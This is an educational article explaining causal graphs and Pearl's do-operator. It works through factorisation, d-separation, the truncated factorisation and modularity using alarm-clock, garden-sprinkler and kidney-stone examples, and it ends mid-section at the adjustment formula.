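# The do-operator: how a causal graph predicts the effect of an intervention

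## Probability distributions over a directed graph

A causal graph is a diagram with points for variables and arrows for the direct influence of one variable on another. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists use such graphs to predict what an action would do, often from records of a population in which nobody took that action. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the modern theory, including the do-operator, a notation for setting a variable. This causal use builds on a purely statistical one, in which the same kind of graph is a compact way to write down the probabilities of many variables at once.

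### Joint, marginal and conditional probability

Suppose a student records, for 100 nights, whether the alarm clock was on (A = 1) or off (A = 0) and whether the student was awake by seven (B = 1) or still asleep (B = 0).

| | Awake by seven (B = 1) | Asleep at seven (B = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on (A = 1) | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Alarm off (A = 0) | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

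We can treat the shares as probabilities. The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values. Here those probabilities are 0.30, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.54, which add up to one. A marginal probability is the probability that one variable takes a given value, whatever the value of the other, and we find it by adding along a row or a column. The alarm was on with probability P(A = 1) = 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, and the student was awake with probability P(B = 1) = 0.36.

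A conditional probability, written P(b|a), is the probability that B = b among the cases where A = a. In *Causal Inference in Statistics*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) describe conditioning as filtering, which discards every case that conflicts with the observation and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Keeping only the 40 nights with the alarm on gives P(B = 1|A = 1) = 30/40 = 0.75. Keeping the other 60 gives P(B = 1|A = 0) = 6/60 = 0.10. In symbols, P(b|a) = P(a, b)/P(a), so P(a, b) = P(a) P(b|a).

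Two variables are independent if filtering on one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. The alarm and the waking are not independent, since the probability of being awake is 0.36 over all nights and 0.75 over nights with the alarm on. Dependence is symmetric, so filtering on the mornings when the student was awake also raises the probability that the alarm was on, from 0.40 to 30/36, or about 0.83.

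### Directed acyclic graphs and factorisation

A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, consists of variables joined by arrows, with no way to follow the arrows from a variable back to itself. If two quantities influence each other, as the price and the quantity sold do in a market, their graph has a cycle and is not a DAG. The parents of a variable are the variables with an arrow directly into it. Its descendants are all the variables reachable from it by following arrows forward.

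The link between a DAG and a distribution starts from a rule that holds for any variables in any order:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) P(x₂|x₁) P(x₃|x₁, x₂) … P(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Now list the variables so that parents always come before their children, and assume that each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its parents. Every factor then shortens, and the joint distribution becomes

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ|paᵢ)

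where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Xᵢ and ∏ᵢ for multiplication over all the variables. A variable without parents contributes its marginal probability. This product is the factorisation of the distribution according to the graph.

Pearl and colleagues illustrate the factorization with the chain clouds → rain → wet pavement → slippery pavement. Few people could say offhand how likely a day is to have clouds, no rain and a dry but slippery pavement, but the separate factors are easier to guess. If the probability of clouds is 0.5, of no rain given clouds 0.75, of a dry pavement given no rain 0.9, and of a slippery pavement given a dry one 0.05, the product is about 0.017. The graph also reduces the number of probabilities to estimate. Four yes-or-no variables have 16 combinations and therefore 15 free probabilities, whereas the chain needs only seven, one for clouds and two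 for each of the other variables. With 45 observations, an analyst filling in the full table has about three per combination, but can pool them into much larger groups by relying on the chain.

The product needs fewer probabilities only because some arrows are missing from the graph. For example, leaving out an arrow from clouds to slipperiness assumes that clouds make no further difference to slipperiness once the state of the pavement is fixed. If that assumption is wrong, the product gives the wrong joint distribution.

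### What a causal arrow adds

A graph with two variables and an arrow between them has no missing arrow, so it places no restriction on the joint distribution. Under A → B, the distribution factorises as P(a) P(b|a). For nights with the alarm on and the student awake, the diary gives 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. Under B → A, it factorises as P(b) P(a|b), which for the same nights is 0.36 × 30/36 = 0.30. The other three cells agree too, because both products equal P(a, b) by the definition of conditional probability. A longer diary would give more precise estimates of the four joint probabilities, but it would not show which graph is right, because both graphs fit any four joint probabilities exactly.

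The arrows in an ordinary DAG only determine which variables go into each conditional probability (Gutmann, 2025, *Actions and their Effects*), whereas in a causal DAG they represent the process in nature that generated the data. A causal DAG therefore adds a claim about what would change if somebody set a variable from outside.

Both causal graphs fit the diary equally well, but they predict different effects when a housemate intervenes. If the housemate switches the alarm on every night, the student will be awake on 75% of mornings under A → B. Under B → A, the figure stays at 36% because the alarm has no influence on waking. If the housemate instead shakes the student awake every morning, the alarm will still have been on for 40% of nights under A → B, but the figure would rise to 83% under B → A.

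Here everyone knows the answer because the alarm is switched on in the evening and the waking comes later, but the table doesn't contain that information. According to a theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, observational data almost always leave the answers to questions about interventions underdetermined. Extra assumptions can sometimes supply part of the missing information. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, note that restrictions on the form of the conditional distributions may distinguish graphs that independence alone cannot, but then the restrictions need to be justified.

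A causal graph can predict an intervention wrongly even when its arrows point the right way. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) warns that a causal DAG is justified only so far as it matches how the world behaves in the setting at hand. In particular, the situation after an intervention must relate to the undisturbed one as the graph represents. For example, a student who switches on the alarm has probably decided to get up, but one whose housemate switched it on may turn over and sleep on. In that case, the 75% forecast is wrong even though the arrow's direction is correct.

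### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes the same system with equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives the variable's value from its parents and a disturbance, a random quantity that stands for everything the graph leaves out. For the diary there are two:

A = U_A

B = f(A, U_B)

Let U_A be 1 with probability 0.40 and 0 otherwise. Let U_B be the kind of night, which is light, ordinary or heavy. On light nights (10%), the student wakes by seven whether or not the alarm rings. On ordinary nights (65%), the student wakes by seven only if the alarm rings. On heavy nights (25%), the student sleeps past seven even if the alarm rings. The function f therefore equals 1 on light nights, A on ordinary nights and 0 on heavy nights. Assume that U_A and U_B are independent, so the kind of night is unrelated to whether the alarm is on.

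The factorisation follows from the independence of the disturbances. The alarm is on and the student is awake when U_A = 1 and the night is light or ordinary. Because the disturbances are independent, this has probability 0.40 × (0.10 + 0.65) = 0.30. The second factor, 0.75, is also P(B = 1|A = 1), since selecting nights with the alarm on does not change the mix of light, ordinary and heavy nights. The product is therefore P(a) P(b|a). With the alarm off, the student is awake only on light nights, which gives 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, as in the table. In a larger DAG, repeating this step for each variable gives the product of every variable's conditional probability given its parents. *Causal Structure Learning* (Heinze-Deml, Maathuis and Meinshausen, 2017) states the general condition that if the disturbances are jointly independent and the graph is a DAG, the distribution factorises according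 to the graph.

Wang and colleagues also give the converse, that every causal DAG can be produced by a set of equations with independent disturbances, and usually by more than one. Suppose 5% of nights are light, 70% ordinary and 20% heavy, and on the remaining 5% the student wakes only if the alarm is off. The chance of waking is again 0.75 with the alarm on and 0.10 with it off. An analyst who wants the factors therefore does not need the exact equations.

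The assumption that the disturbances are independent is harder to drop. If the alarm is broken, and early appointments lead the student both to switch it on and to wake early from nerves, then the equations are A = U_A and B = U_B, and the shared cause makes U_A and U_B dependent. These equations could produce exactly the diary's numbers. But their graph has no arrow between A and B, so it factorises as P(a) P(b), which gives 0.40 × 0.36 = 0.144 for a cell in which the diary has 0.30. The usual remedy is to add appointments to the graph as a variable with arrows into both A and B.

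Wang and colleagues remark that statisticians new to causal models often consider independent disturbances a mild assumption, because it resembles a familiar one from regression. Many of them would consider the absence of unmeasured common causes a very strong assumption.

### Open and blocked paths

In a larger graph, two variables can be dependent without an arrow between them. A path is a sequence of variables in which an arrow, pointing either way, joins each variable to the next. The variables in the middle of a path determine whether it carries dependence from one end to the other.

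Adding a third variable to the diary, C, for catching the eight o'clock train, gives the chain A → B → C. Suppose the student catches the train with probability 0.9 if awake by seven and 0.2 if not. The probability of catching it is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725 with the alarm on and 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.27 with the alarm off, so C depends on A. Among mornings when the student was awake by seven, however, the probability is 0.9 whether the alarm was on or off, because conditioning on B blocks the path from A to C.

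A fork, in which the middle variable is a common cause, behaves the same way. In an example from Pearl and colleagues, hot weather raises both ice cream sales and violent crime in a city, so the two rise and fall together. Among days with the same temperature, the association disappears, provided nothing else links sales and crime.

A common effect, by contrast, blocks a path until it is conditioned on, which most people find surprising. Pearl and colleagues use the example of two fair coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins are independent, and the path coin 1 → bell ← coin 2 is blocked. Among the tosses where the bell rang, three outcomes are equally likely, and coin 1 shows heads in two of them, a probability of 2/3. That probability falls to 1/2 if coin 2 is known to show heads and rises to 1 if coin 2 is known to show tails. Conditioning on the bell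 has opened the path, although neither coin influences the other.

Conditioning on a descendant of the common effect also makes the causes dependent. Suppose we can't hear the bell but have a witness who always reports a ring when the bell rings, and who also reports one half the time when it is silent. Given a report of ringing, coin 1 shows heads with probability 0.5/0.875, or about 0.57. If we also learn that coin 2 shows heads, the probability drops to 0.5.

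The general rule, which Pearl named d-separation, combines these patterns. Conditioning on a set of variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a common effect that is not in the set and has no descendants in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given the set. For example, in the graph Z → W ← X → Y, Z and Y are independent at first. Conditioning on W makes them dependent, and conditioning on X as well makes them independent again.

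An open path makes dependence likely but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose X is a fair coin flip, and Y is 1 exactly when X matches a second, independent fair flip. X is a parent of Y, but the two are independent because Y is 1 half the time whether X is heads or tails. Such cases are rare because they need exactly balanced probabilities, but Wang and colleagues caution that nearly balanced cases, in which the dependence is too weak to detect easily, may be fairly common.

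### Graphs that imply the same independencies

Blocked paths imply independences that data can contradict. If the alarm were still associated with catching the train on mornings when the student was awake, the chain A → B → C would be wrong. But the chain, the reversed chain A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C all imply only that A and C are independent given B, so no set of independence tests can tell them apart, as *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains. The common effect A → B ← C can be distinguished from these three because A and C are independent until one conditions on B.

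In general, two DAGs imply the same independencies exactly when they have arrows between the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and the same cases where two variables with no arrow between them both have arrows into a third. Thomas Verma and Pearl proved this in 1990, and *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) restates it.

The chain and the fork both fit the three-variable table from the student's diary exactly. The student catches the train on 45.2% of mornings overall. With a housemate switching the alarm on every night, this rises to 72.5% if the chain is the causal graph and stays at 45.2% if the fork is.

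## The sprinkler: setting one variable to a value

A garden sprinkler runs mostly on clear days. Clouds make rain more likely, and the grass gets wet from the rain, the sprinkler or both. *An introduction to graphical models* (Murphy, 2001) gives a small network for this garden, adapted from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The network has four variables, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no: C for a cloudy sky, S for the sprinkler being on, R for rain and W for wet grass.

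| Variable | Parents | Probability that it equals 1 |
|---|---|---|
| C (cloudy) | none | 0.5 |
| S (sprinkler on) | C | 0.1 if cloudy, 0.5 if clear |
| R (rain) | C | 0.8 if cloudy, 0.2 if clear |
| W (wet grass) | S and R | 0.99 with both, 0.9 with either alone, 0 with neither |

The joint distribution factorises as P(c) P(s|c) P(r|c) P(w|s, r). The sprinkler is on with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30, and a similar sum gives 0.647 for wet grass.

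Someone who finds the sprinkler on can infer that the sky is probably clear and that rain is unlikely. They can't infer this if they turned it on themselves without checking the sky, because their decision didn't depend on it. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 1994) illustrates the same difference with a barometer, where a low reading is evidence of a coming storm unless somebody produced it by tampering with the instrument. Conditioning on "the barometer reads x" gives the same answer in both situations, so the do-operator provides a separate notation for the action.

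### Deleting an equation

The definition of do(x) is easiest to state with a structural causal model. For the garden, the equations are:

C = U_C

S = f_S(C, U_S)

R = f_R(C, U_R)

W = f_W(S, R, U_W)

The four disturbances are independent. We can choose them to reproduce the probabilities in the table. For example, let U_S be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let f_S turn the sprinkler on if U_S is below 0.1 on a cloudy day or below 0.5 on a clear one.

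Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, defines an intervention as an edit to such a model. To set X to x, delete the equation for X and insert x wherever X appears in the remaining equations. Pearl calls this an atomic intervention when it sets a single variable to a fixed value. For do(S = 1), the edited model is:

C = U_C

S = 1

R = f_R(C, U_R)

W = f_W(1, R, U_W)

These equations produce the interventional distribution, written P(c, r, w|do(S = 1)). The disturbance U_S no longer affects anything, and neither clouds nor habit influences the sprinkler.

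Conditioning on S = 1, by contrast, keeps all four original equations and discards the days on which S came out as 0. The remaining days are mostly clear because, under f_S, the sprinkler is on more often when the sky is clear. After the intervention, S equals 1 every day, whatever the weather, so no days are discarded.

Despite the vertical bar, P(w|do(S = 1)) is not a conditional probability in the original distribution. That distribution assigns probabilities to the 16 combinations of cloud, sprinkler, rain and wet grass, and no set of those combinations represents the event that somebody turned the sprinkler on from outside.

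### Deleting arrows

In the graph, do(x) deletes every arrow into X and keeps the others. Turning the sprinkler on removes C → S and keeps C → R, R → W and S → W. The only remaining path between the sky and the sprinkler runs through the grass (W), where two arrows meet, so it is blocked unless we condition on W.

An intervention that sets a variable X can change only the descendants of X. Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, proves this from the equations. If a variable is not a descendant of X, then X does not appear in that variable's equation or in the equations of its ancestors, so deleting the equation for X does not affect it. In the garden, turning on the sprinkler can affect the grass but not the clouds or the rain.

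In *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, Makhija (2026) points out that deleting arrows and deleting an equation are not literally the same operation, since one produces a graph and the other produces equations. Textbooks commonly present them as two views of one operation. The graph also loses information. Deleting C → S gives the same graph for do(S = 1) and do(S = 0), although the sprinkler is on in one case and off in the other. Makhija set out to find a sense in which the two edits are equivalent, as conjectured in a 2025 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

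Makhija's solution is to compare the arrows that remain. An equation depends on a variable if changing that variable alone can change the result, for at least one setting of everything else. Drawing an arrow for each such dependence gives the dependency graph of the equations. The theorem states that two procedures always lead to the same graph:

- replace the equations of the chosen variables with constants, then draw the dependency graph
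- draw the dependency graph first, then delete every arrow into the chosen variables

The intervention replaces the equation for each variable it sets with a constant. A constant depends on nothing, so no arrows enter those variables. The other equations don't change, so their arrows remain.

An analyst's graph may contain unused arrows, which match no dependence in the equations. Suppose a cautious analyst adds an arrow from clouds to wet grass, although f_W does not depend on the clouds. Turning the sprinkler on deletes only C → S, so the extra arrow stays in the edited drawing but is absent from the graph of the edited equations. If the intervention wets the grass instead, it deletes every arrow into W, including the extra one, and the two graphs agree. Makhija proves that they agree for a given intervention exactly when every unused arrow points into a variable that the intervention sets.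 They agree for all interventions exactly when the drawing has no unused arrows.

An unused arrow does not affect the predictions, because the equations alone determine the values, but it makes the graph a less exact record of what depends on what. Makhija also gives an example in which every arrow is used but an intervention upstream has no effect on Y. In it, B copies A, and Y equals 1 only if A and B differ. B takes whatever value A is set to, so Y is always 0, even though A is an ancestor of Y.

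The main results are proved in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem about arrows holds even for graphs with cycles, but the later results about the values an intervention produces require an acyclic graph. Makhija's models are deterministic and contain no probabilities. They show which dependencies remain once the disturbances are given, and deriving a distribution from this requires a further argument.

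### From equations to the truncated factorisation

The edited equations still have independent disturbances and an acyclic graph, so the new distribution factorises according to the new graph. We then need to find each factor.

The factor for X is simple. After do(x), X equals x with probability 1 and any other value with probability 0.

For any other variable Vᵢ, the factor is the probability that fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ) equals vᵢ when the parents have the values paᵢ. The parents get their values from other disturbances, which are independent of Uᵢ, so learning those values does not change the distribution of Uᵢ. The factor therefore depends only on the function fᵢ and the distribution of Uᵢ. The intervention changes neither, so the factor is still P(vᵢ|paᵢ). If X is one of the parents, its value in paᵢ is now x.

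Multiplying the factors gives the truncated factorisation:

P(v₁, …, vₙ|do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ|paᵢ), taken over every variable except X, if the values v₁, …, vₙ include X = x

P(v₁, …, vₙ|do(x)) = 0 otherwise

For the sprinkler, this becomes

P(c, r, w|do(S = 1)) = P(c) P(r|c) P(w|S = 1, r)

The factor P(s|c) has gone, and the value 1 has taken the place of s in the factor for the grass.

The formula also no longer contains the functions. Pearl (2019), writing in *Probabilistic Reasoning* for Russell's textbook, stresses that this is useful in practice because the graph and the observed conditional probabilities are enough to predict an intervention.

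The derivation fails if the disturbances are dependent. Suppose the gardener waters more on hot days, hot days also dry the grass faster, and heat is missing from the graph. Days with the sprinkler on are hotter than average, so the observed chance of wet grass on those days is lower than it would be if an intervention ran the sprinkler every day. The remedy, as with the early appointments in the alarm-clock example, is to add the shared cause, here heat, to the graph.

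### Seeing the sprinkler on and turning it on

The table below covers the days with the sprinkler on. The second column gives the probability of each combination in the undisturbed garden. The next two columns give the probabilities after seeing the sprinkler on and after turning it on, and the last gives the chance of wet grass in each case.

| Sky and rain | Joint probability with S = 1 | After seeing S = 1 | After do(S = 1) | Chance of wet grass |
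|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, rain | 0.04 | 0.133 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Cloudy, no rain | 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Clear, rain | 0.05 | 0.167 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Clear, no rain | 0.20 | 0.667 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | |

Seeing the sprinkler on lowers the probability of clouds from 0.5 to 1/6 and the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.3. The grass is then wet with probability 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.927. Turning the sprinkler on leaves the probabilities of clouds and rain at 0.5 each, and the grass is wet with probability 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.945.

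The gap between 0.927 and 0.945 is small because a running sprinkler nearly always wets the grass, with or without rain. The gap is larger when the sprinkler is off. On days when the sprinkler happens to be off, the sky is cloudy with probability 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64, and the grass is wet with probability 0.527. If somebody turns the sprinkler off every day, only rain can wet the grass, so the grass is wet with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

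Turning the sprinkler on rather than off raises the chance of wet grass by 0.945 − 0.45, or 49.5 percentage points. Comparing days when the sprinkler happened to be on with days when it was off gives a difference of only 40 points. This comparison understates the effect because rain is more common on days when the sprinkler is off, and rain also wets the grass.

Within one kind of sky, seeing and doing agree. On cloudy days with the sprinkler on, the grass is wet with probability 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.972, and on clear days the figure is 0.918. Both hold whether somebody turned the sprinkler on or found it running. Only the weights differ. Seeing gives cloudy days a weight of 1/6, whereas doing gives them their ordinary weight of 1/2:

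seeing: 1/6 × 0.972 + 5/6 × 0.918 = 0.927

doing: 1/2 × 0.972 + 1/2 × 0.918 = 0.945

Analysts can estimate a treatment's effect from hospital records by averaging over the treatment's parents, weighting each combination of their values by its ordinary probability. This is called adjustment for parents.

Pearl's 1994 paper proves the agreement within each kind of sky by adding a variable F to the graph, with a single arrow into S. When F is idle, the sprinkler responds to the sky as usual. When F is do(1), the sprinkler is on regardless of the sky. Ordinary conditioning on F = do(1) in the enlarged graph then gives the truncated factorisation. If we also condition on S and its parent C, every path from F to the rain and the grass is blocked, so once we know the sky and the state of the sprinkler, knowing whether somebody intervened tells us nothing more about the rain or the grass.

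The same construction shows how do(x) fits into ordinary probability theory. An analyst can represent an action as one more variable, as the decision diagrams of the 1980s did, but must then list every action in advance and estimate the consequences of each separately. With a causal graph, the analyst can instead use a single rule for all actions.

### Two ways of dividing the joint distribution

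Both operations take the same joint probabilities and rescale them. Write v for a full set of values that includes X = x, and pa for the values of X's parents in v. Conditioning divides by the overall probability of x:

P(v|x) = P(v)/P(x)

Intervening divides by the probability of x given its parents:

P(v|do(x)) = P(v)/P(x|pa)

The second line is another form of the truncated factorisation, since P(x|pa) is a factor of P(v) and dividing by P(x|pa) removes that factor.

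Suppose that half of 1,000 days are cloudy, and that the sprinkler runs on 50 of the 500 cloudy days and 250 of the 500 clear ones. Conditioning on the sprinkler being on keeps these 300 days and weights them equally, so clear days outnumber cloudy ones five to one. Intervening to turn the sprinkler on gives each of the 50 cloudy days a weight of ten and each of the 250 clear days a weight of two, so each group counts as 500 days again. The 50 cloudy days with the sprinkler on then also represent the 450 cloudy days when it was off.

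The version with division breaks down when P(x|pa) is zero. Suppose somebody wets the grass with a hose every day, so that the intervention is do(W = 1). In the undisturbed garden, the grass is never wet without rain or the sprinkler, so for days with neither, the division is 0/0. The product P(c) P(s|c) P(r|c) avoids the division and gives these days their correct total probability of 0.29. However, the product version needs a value for every factor it keeps. If the sprinkler had never run, we could not estimate from the records how often it wets the grass.

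### Measuring the difference in bits

The two divisions also lead to a simple measure of how far apart seeing and doing are. Dividing one result by the other cancels P(v):

P(v|x)/P(v|do(x)) = P(x|pa)/P(x)

For the sprinkler, this ratio depends only on the sky and whether the sprinkler is on. With the sprinkler on, it is 0.1/0.3, or one third, for a cloudy sky and 0.5/0.3, or five thirds, for a clear one. With the sprinkler off, it is 0.9/0.7 for a cloudy sky and 0.5/0.7 for a clear one.

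Now take the logarithm of the ratio to base 2 and average it over the days of the undisturbed garden:

0.05 log₂(1/3) + 0.25 log₂(5/3) + 0.45 log₂(9/7) + 0.25 log₂(5/7) ≈ 0.147 bits

The average log ratio of seeing to doing is the average of log P(x|pa)/P(x), which is by definition the mutual information between X and its parents. Mutual information measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only when the two are independent.

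The uncertainty about whether the sprinkler is on is 0.881 bits, and knowing the sky removes 0.147 bits of it, or about a sixth. The difference between seeing and doing averages 0.350 bits on days with the sprinkler on and 0.060 bits on days with it off, because a running sprinkler is stronger evidence about the sky than an idle one.

Raginsky derived a more general result that covers interventions on several variables at once. It uses directed information, a quantity that the engineer James Massey introduced in 1990 to study communication channels with feedback. *Directed Information*, a monograph by Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), presents the same result. For an intervention on one variable, with all the others as outcomes, the directed information reduces to the mutual information between that variable and its parents.

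If X has no parents, or is independent of them, the measure is zero and conditioning gives the right answer for every outcome. Assigning a treatment by coin toss has this effect. Otherwise, because the measure covers the whole joint distribution, it can overstate the problem for an analyst who cares about only one variable. The same calculation for the grass alone gives an average of only about 0.013 bits, so nearly all the difference between finding the sprinkler on and turning it on concerns the weather.

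### When one outcome has the same probability either way

For some outcomes, the difference vanishes altogether. The two probabilities of an outcome Y that is not itself a parent of X are

P(y|x) = ∑ P(y|x, pa) P(pa|x)

P(y|do(x)) = ∑ P(y|x, pa) P(pa)

where ∑ adds over all values of the parents. If Y is independent of the parents once X is known, then P(y|x, pa) is the same for every pa. The weights no longer matter, and both sums equal P(y|x). On the graph, it is enough that conditioning on X blocks every path between its parents and Y.

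The sprinkler and the grass fail this test, because the path from the sky through the rain to the grass stays open when we condition on S. But Pearl's textbook version of the example includes another variable, slipperiness, which we can add to this garden as a child of W. Murphy calculates that seeing wet grass raises the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.708 and the probability that the sprinkler is on from 0.30 to 0.430. Wetting the grass with a hose leaves them at 0.5 and 0.30. The two joint distributions differ, but the probability of a slippery lawn is the same in both because slipperiness depends only on wetness.

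Pearl describes this condition as sufficient in his 1994 text, but the formula below it has "iff" ("if and only if"). The text's wording is safer to follow because the two sums can also be equal by accident. Suppose a day is equally likely to be cool, mild or hot, and a gardener waters the seedlings on 20% of cool days, 50% of mild days and 80% of hot days. Watered seedlings sprout with probability 0.3 on cool and hot days and 0.6 on mild days. Watered days are hot more often than average and cool less often, but these changes cancel because cool and hot days have the same chance of sprouting. The probability of sprouting is therefore 0.4 whether we observe that the seedlings were watered or intervene to water them, even though sprouting depends on temperature among watered days. A slight change in the gardener's habits would usually end this agreement, whereas agreement that comes from the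 graph holds for any probabilities.

### Causal Bayesian networks

So far the truncated factorisation has followed from the equations. Pearl also uses it to define a causal Bayesian network without mentioning equations. In *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl start from a collection of distributions, one for each way of setting some of the variables and one for the undisturbed system. A DAG is a causal Bayesian network for this collection if the truncated factorisation gives the correct distribution for every intervention. When an intervention sets several variables, the product omits the factor for each of them.

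This is a demanding requirement because each of the garden's four variables can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, which gives 3⁴ = 81 distributions. A causal Bayesian network generates all of them from one graph and nine probabilities: one for the clouds, two each for the sprinkler and the rain, and four for the grass.

The word "every" matters because a wrong graph can predict some interventions correctly. Suppose an analyst reverses the arrow between clouds and rain, so that the graph has R → C → S, with S and R still pointing to W. This graph fits the undisturbed garden exactly as well as the right one. It also correctly predicts the effect of setting the sprinkler, because C is still the only parent of S and the formula still divides by P(s|c). Pearl notes that the formula depends on the graph only through the parents of the variable being set.

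Then a film crew soaks the garden every day with a rain machine. Artificial rain does not bring clouds, so the sky is still cloudy half the time and the sprinkler still runs on 30% of days, as the correct graph predicts. The reversed graph wrongly predicts that the sky will be cloudy with probability P(C = 1|R = 1) = 0.8 and that the sprinkler will run on only 18% of days. An experiment on the sprinkler alone would not have revealed this error.

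### Modularity

Checking 81 distributions one by one would be laborious, and in larger systems impossible. Modularity breaks the requirement into smaller parts. It is the assumption that an intervention on one variable leaves every other mechanism unchanged. In terms of probabilities, the distribution of each variable given its parents stays the same under any intervention that does not set that variable itself:

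P(vᵢ|paᵢ, do(x)) = P(vᵢ|paᵢ)

The parent values paᵢ must be compatible with the intervention. For example, do(S = 1) should leave the chance of rain at 0.8 when it is cloudy, and the chance of wet grass at 0.9 when the sprinkler is on and there is no rain.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that a DAG is a causal Bayesian network exactly when modularity holds and every interventional distribution factorises according to the graph. To derive the truncated factorisation from these two conditions, they write the distribution after the intervention as a product of each variable's probability given its parents. The factors of the variables that the intervention sets equal 1, since those variables have their chosen values with certainty. By modularity, every other factor is the same as in the undisturbed system. To prove the converse, they compute P(vᵢ|paᵢ) from the truncated product, and the remaining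 factors cancel.

Modularity makes a causal graph a claim about the world. By definition, do(S = 1) changes only one equation, but a person who turns a real tap may change other things too. Whether they do is a factual question, which an experimenter could test by measuring the two frequencies compared in each equation of the form above.

An experimenter could run the sprinkler on randomly chosen days and record the weather and whether the grass is wet. Suppose the grass is wet on 98% of the days without rain, instead of the expected 90%, because people open the tap further than the timer does. Then the mechanism for the grass has changed, so modularity fails and the forecast of 0.945 is too low. No amount of data from the undisturbed garden could have revealed this, because nobody had yet turned the tap by hand. Bareinboim and colleagues call such testable assumptions the empirical content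 of a causal Bayesian network. If any of them fails, the graph will mispredict at least one intervention.

Modularity also helps people draw a graph before any experiment. They can take one variable at a time and ask whether interventions on other variables would still affect it if its parents were held fixed, which is easier than judging a whole interventional distribution. Bareinboim and colleagues use fire and smoke as an example. Few people would accept that clearing the smoke puts out the fire, so someone drawing the graph can leave out the arrow from smoke to fire. These judgements can still be wrong, particularly in systems with feedback.

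### The origins of the formula

Economists had the idea of predicting a policy's effect by changing an equation half a century before Pearl introduced his notation. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces the idea to a 1943 paper by the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo. Haavelmo considered a government that decides to hold national income at a given level. The equations for consumption and investment stay the same, but the equation for income gains a term for government spending, which the government adjusts to keep income constant whatever people consume and invest.

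Haavelmo therefore kept the equation and added a term to it. In 1960, Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed "wiping out" the equation instead, which is the edit that do(x) now denotes. Income has the same fixed value either way, so the difference matters little for the variables downstream. But only Haavelmo's version describes how the government would carry out the policy.

The formula for the resulting probabilities came from other fields. In 1986, the epidemiologist James Robins published the G-computation formula, based on event trees, which branch at each possible development. Pearl acknowledged in a 1995 paper that the truncated factorisation follows from it. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines stated the result for causal graphs in 1993 as the Manipulation Theorem. Their theorem is more general than the rule for setting one variable, because it allows an intervention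 to modify several conditional probabilities at once. They also reported that Fienberg had independently conjectured the formula in a seminar in 1991.

Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter defined what they called directed stochastic kernels while studying how much information a channel with feedback can carry. Raginsky shows that these kernels are the same products as Pearl's interventional distributions. In Tatikonda and Mitter's setting, an engineer knows which signals each transmitter and receiver can use, so the parents of each variable are part of the design.

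The notation took longer to settle. Pearl's 1995 paper uses set(x) for the intervention and marks the value with a small check in the formulas. The two notations overlapped, though set(x) is often taken as the forerunner of do(x). According to a footnote in Pearl's 1994 paper, Moisés Goldszmidt and Pearl used do(X = x) in 1992, and Pearl switched to set(X = x) in 1993. The 1994 paper returns to do, with a hat over the variable as shorthand. Pearl's 2000 book still uses all three forms, while the statistician Steffen Lauritzen preferred a double bar, P(v‖x), to distinguish an intervention from ordinary conditioning.

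## Kidney stones: computing the effect of a treatment from hospital records

Doctors often choose a treatment for reasons that also affect how well the patient does, so hospital records raise the same problem as the sprinkler. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) reported results for 1,052 patients with kidney stones. Of these, 350 had open surgery, in which the surgeon exposes the kidney, and 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation through a small puncture in the skin. Most of the others had shock-wave treatment, which we don't consider here. A treatment counted as a success if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 millimetres after three months.

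Keyhole surgery succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%. Keyhole surgery also cost about half as much, at an estimated £1,861 against £3,500. But if we divide the patients by the diameter of the stone, open surgery did better in both groups:

| | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stones (under 2 cm) | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 357 |
| Large stones (2 cm or more) | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 343 |
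| All | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | 700 |

### Adjusting for stone size

Bottou explains in *Confounding* that doctors tried to reserve open surgery for patients with very large stones. Large stones are also harder to remove. Stone size is therefore a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome.

Write S for stone size, X for the operation and Y for success, and suppose for now that size is the only parent of the operation. The graph has arrows S → X, S → Y and X → Y, so the joint distribution is P(s) P(x|s) P(y|x, s). Setting the operation removes the factor P(x|s). Adding up what remains over the two sizes gives

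P(y|do(x)) = ∑ P(y|x, s) P(s)

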